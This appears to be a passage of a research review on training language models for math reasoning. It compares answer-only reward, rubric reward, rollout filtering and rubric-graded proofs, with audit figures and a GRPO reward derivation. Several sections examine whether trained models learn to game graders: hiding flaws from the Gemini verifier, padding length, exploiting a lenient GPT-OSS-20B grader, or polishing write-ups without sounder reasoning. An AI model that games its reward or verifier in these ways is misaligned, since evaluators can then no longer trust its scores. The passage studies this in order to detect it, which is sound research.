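The rubric scorer detected flawed solutions with correct answers at an F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a Qwen3-4B model that had a list of flaw types but no rubric. The rubric scorer had also learned from Gemini's scores, so Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of the rubrics from that of a strong teacher model. Of the solutions that the scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

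### More problems solved, fewer unexplained jumps

For their main result, Yuan and colleagues estimated how often a model would produce at least one right answer with sound reasoning in 1,024 tries at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Gemini judged the reasoning. The share rose from 26.7% of problems under answer-only reward to 62.6% under rubric reward. The share with at least one right answer, regardless of reasoning, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%.

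A problem counts as solved after one success in 1,024 tries, so the result is sensitive to flawed solutions that Gemini misses. In the earlier audit, Gemini passed about 3% of flawed solutions. If a model reached the right answer by invalid steps in 100 of its tries and Gemini's misses were independent, Gemini would have a 95% chance of passing at least one. The misses can't be that independent on every problem, because the answer-trained model had right answers but no verified solution on 31% of problems. But a model that reaches more right answers gives Gemini more chances to miss a flaw, so part of the rubric-trained model's gain could come from flawed solutions that Gemini passed.

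Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini sort the flaws in both models' correct solutions.

| Kind of flaw | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained jumps ("miracle steps") | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

They attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer solutions. This is plausible, since a model that writes out every step has more chances to make a mistake.

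The 71% fall in unexplained jumps is harder to interpret because the counts leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Yuan and colleagues excluded these solutions to look only at flaws that a rubric reward could correct. But a model trained to satisfy rubrics should get full marks more often, including for some flawed solutions. Suppose each model wrote 200 solutions with unexplained jumps, and Gemini gave full marks to 25 from the answer-trained model and 150 from the rubric-trained model. The counts would match the published 175 and 50, even though both models wrote the same number of solutions with unexplained jumps.

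Yuan and colleagues also consider whether models could game the reward by writing longer solutions. They argue against this because longer solutions were less likely to be right and sound, with a correlation of −0.24. But harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more failures, so the correlation would be negative even if the scorer favoured length. A better test would compare the scores of long and short solutions that experts consider equally good.

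### What the human check found

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and verified the results, so a flaw that Gemini tends to miss could have passed all three stages. This makes the human check important. It extended the earlier audit to the rubric-trained model and covered four solutions from each model to each of the same problems. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose those four.

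| | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Flawed, by annotators | 152 (37.7%) | 153 (33.5%) |
| Flagged by Gemini | 185 (45.9%) | 204 (44.6%) |
| Flawed but passed by Gemini | 8 | 1 |

The rubric-trained model produced 304 sound solutions, compared with 251 for the other model, but almost the same number of flawed ones. Its flawed share was 4.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about 2 points higher to 11 points lower. That interval is too narrow because the calculation treats four solutions to the same problem as independent.

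This comparison may understate the improvement. The rubric-trained model had at least one right answer on 139 problems, compared with 121 for the answer-trained model. If the extra problems were harder, they would tend to raise the rubric-trained model's flawed share. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved would remove much of this effect.

The last row of the table suggests that training did not teach the model to hide flaws from Gemini, the verifier. If it had, Gemini should have missed more flaws in the rubric-trained model's work, but it missed fewer. The annotators also checked Gemini's rubric scores on 1,320 solutions and judged only 19 of them wrong. This shows that Gemini applied the rubrics as written, but a solution can satisfy every line of a rubric and still contain an invalid step.

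### What answer-only reward already teaches

Rewarding only the answer can also improve reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems by answer-only reward. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that K tries include a right answer reached by correct reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

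1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose five of ten solutions have right answers but only two of those are also sound. With three tries, the chance of a right answer is 92%, but the chance of a right answer with sound reasoning is 53%.

When Wen and colleagues scored only the answers, the untrained model caught up with the trained one after enough tries. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even at 1,024 tries. The gap was smaller on two easier sets, and the trained model did no better on a fifth set with many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning. It can make mistakes, but it wasn't used in training, so training didn't directly reward reasoning that this judge would accept.

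Wen and colleagues explain the result with a theorem about GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same problem. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Relative to that average, the expected reward is (1 − p)(α − β) for a sound attempt and −p(α − β) for an unsound one. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever α is larger than β.

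For example, suppose 20% of attempts are sound (p = 0.2). Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), and unsound ones 30% of the time (β = 0.3). The average reward is then 0.42. Sound attempts receive 0.48 more than that on average, and unsound ones 0.12 less. Answer-only reward discourages unsound reasoning only because such reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. An unsound attempt that reaches the right answer receives 0.58 more than the average, the same as a sound attempt that does.

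The theorem's condition can therefore fail on badly chosen problems. The wrong rule "subtract the sizes, then write a minus" gives the right answer on problems like (−8) − (−5). If every training problem had that form, and the wrong rule and the correct method had the same slip rate, α would equal β and the reward would favour neither. If the wrong rule were easier to carry out, training would favour it. Including problems such as (−5) − (−8), where the rule gives the wrong answer, would restore the gap between α and β.

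*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) offers a way to check whether a trace that reached the right answer deserves its reward. The researchers cut off the last 10% of the trace and had the model finish it again. For short traces on hard problems, the new endings were right as little as 74% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that rewarding such traces reinforces low-quality reasoning. A failure rate of about a quarter does suggest that the earlier steps often hadn't established the answer, though the decisive step may instead have come in the last tenth.

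#### How far the findings agree

Wen and colleagues compare training on answer-only reward with no such training, while Yuan and colleagues compare it with training on rubric reward. Answer-only reward could therefore improve reasoning and still leave many flaws that training on rubric reward would correct.

Wen and colleagues' data support this. As training went on, a larger share of right answers came with correct reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the tracked training problems correctly almost every time, but the median share was still only about 70%. At that point, rewarding only the answer gives the model nothing more to learn from. If all eight attempts at a problem reach the right answer, they all earn 1, and none scores above average even if three have flawed reasoning. A rubric that gave the five sound attempts 10 and the three flawed ones 6 would still favour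 the sound ones.

The remaining 30% is close to the 38% that annotators found in Yuan and colleagues' answer-trained model, though the models, problems and graders differ. *FAPO* (2025) reports that a machine grader found flaws in 20% to 40% of several models' right answers before this kind of training. In a simulation of training, the flawed share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose, which seems to contradict the improvement Wen and colleagues found. Their evidence is better on this point because they measured an actual training run, while the simulation used a model's accuracy on each problem as a stand-in for its stage of learning.

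Some of the remaining flaws are probably minor. Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages. Copies trained on later-stage traces were more accurate, even when the machine grader had found errors in those traces.

### Filtering out flawed solutions

Researchers can also leave flawed solutions out of training. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) compared how each attempt would change the model's parameters with how a set of worked solutions that people preferred would change them. They dropped an attempt if the two changes pointed in opposing directions, whether or not its answer was right.

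One dropped solution is about a triangle in which angle A is 60° and angle B is twice angle C. The model wrote that B was 2 × 60 = 120, then that C was 180 − 60 − 120 = 40, and finally that B was 2 × 40 = 80. The final answer is right, but 180 − 60 − 120 is 0, not 40. A reward based only on the final answer would have given this solution full credit.

The filter dropped right answers with flawed reasoning more often than sound ones, but it also dropped many sound ones. For Llama-3-8B, the largest of the five models, 2.1% of the right answers the filter dropped in mathematics had invalid steps, compared with 0.8% of those it kept. Another 27% of the dropped answers and 11% of the kept ones were "reasoning shortcuts", which skip important steps but contain no wrong ones. About 70% of the dropped right answers had no recorded flaw. GPT-4o supplied the labels and disagreed with people on 7 of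 100 solutions, so a rate as low as 2% is very uncertain.

Models trained on the filtered solutions usually gave more correct answers. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 55.7% with ordinary training to 68.3% with filtering. But the filter also introduced information from the preferred worked solutions throughout training, so removing flawed reasoning may not explain the whole gain. Shu and colleagues compared the reasoning in kept and dropped training solutions, but that comparison doesn't show whether the trained model reasons more soundly.

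### Rubric marks for whole proofs

Proofs often have no final answer to reward, so a rubric may be the only practical option. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on olympiad proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme for each problem, following Ma and colleagues' method. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B marked proofs during training, and Gemini 3 Pro marked the final tests.

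| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating a larger model's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on rubric marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Training on rubric grades added almost nothing to the model's score on the first set of proofs and about 12 percentage points on the second. The model also gained 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench. This is the best evidence that it improved at mathematics, because that test checks final answers and a lenient proof grader can't inflate the score.

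An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was gaming Gemini. Gemini's marks were occasionally a little generous, and they differed substantially from the evaluator's on one proof, which contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. But the model had trained on GPT-OSS-20B's marks, so any tricks it learned would be most likely to work on that grader. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B's marks with an expert's before and after training would be a more direct check. Using a different grader for the final tests still helps, because a trick that fooled only GPT-OSS-20B wouldn't have raised the scores in the table.

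### Better reasoning or better writing

A model can learn to get high scores from a trace grader without changing how it reasons. For instance, it might still recall an answer but learn to write a valid derivation where it used to make an unexplained jump.

Marks alone can't show whether training improved a model's reasoning or mainly its writing, so the same model would have to be tested before and after training. If the share of valid traces rose but editing a step changed the answer no more often than before, training would have improved the writing more than the reasoning. The model should also do better on problems with new numbers if it had learned to derive its answers, but not if it had only learned to present remembered answers better.

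The gains in correct answers under rubric reward suggest that training changed more than presentation. But they don't show what happened on problems whose answers the model could already recall, where better writing alone would raise the rubric score. Yuan and colleagues could test this by editing the rubric-trained model's derivations, starting with problems where it wrote full derivations and the answer-trained model made unexplained jumps. If the edits rarely changed the answer, the rubric-trained model would still be relying on the same source for its answers as the answer-trained model, even though its written solutions no longer contained the jumps.
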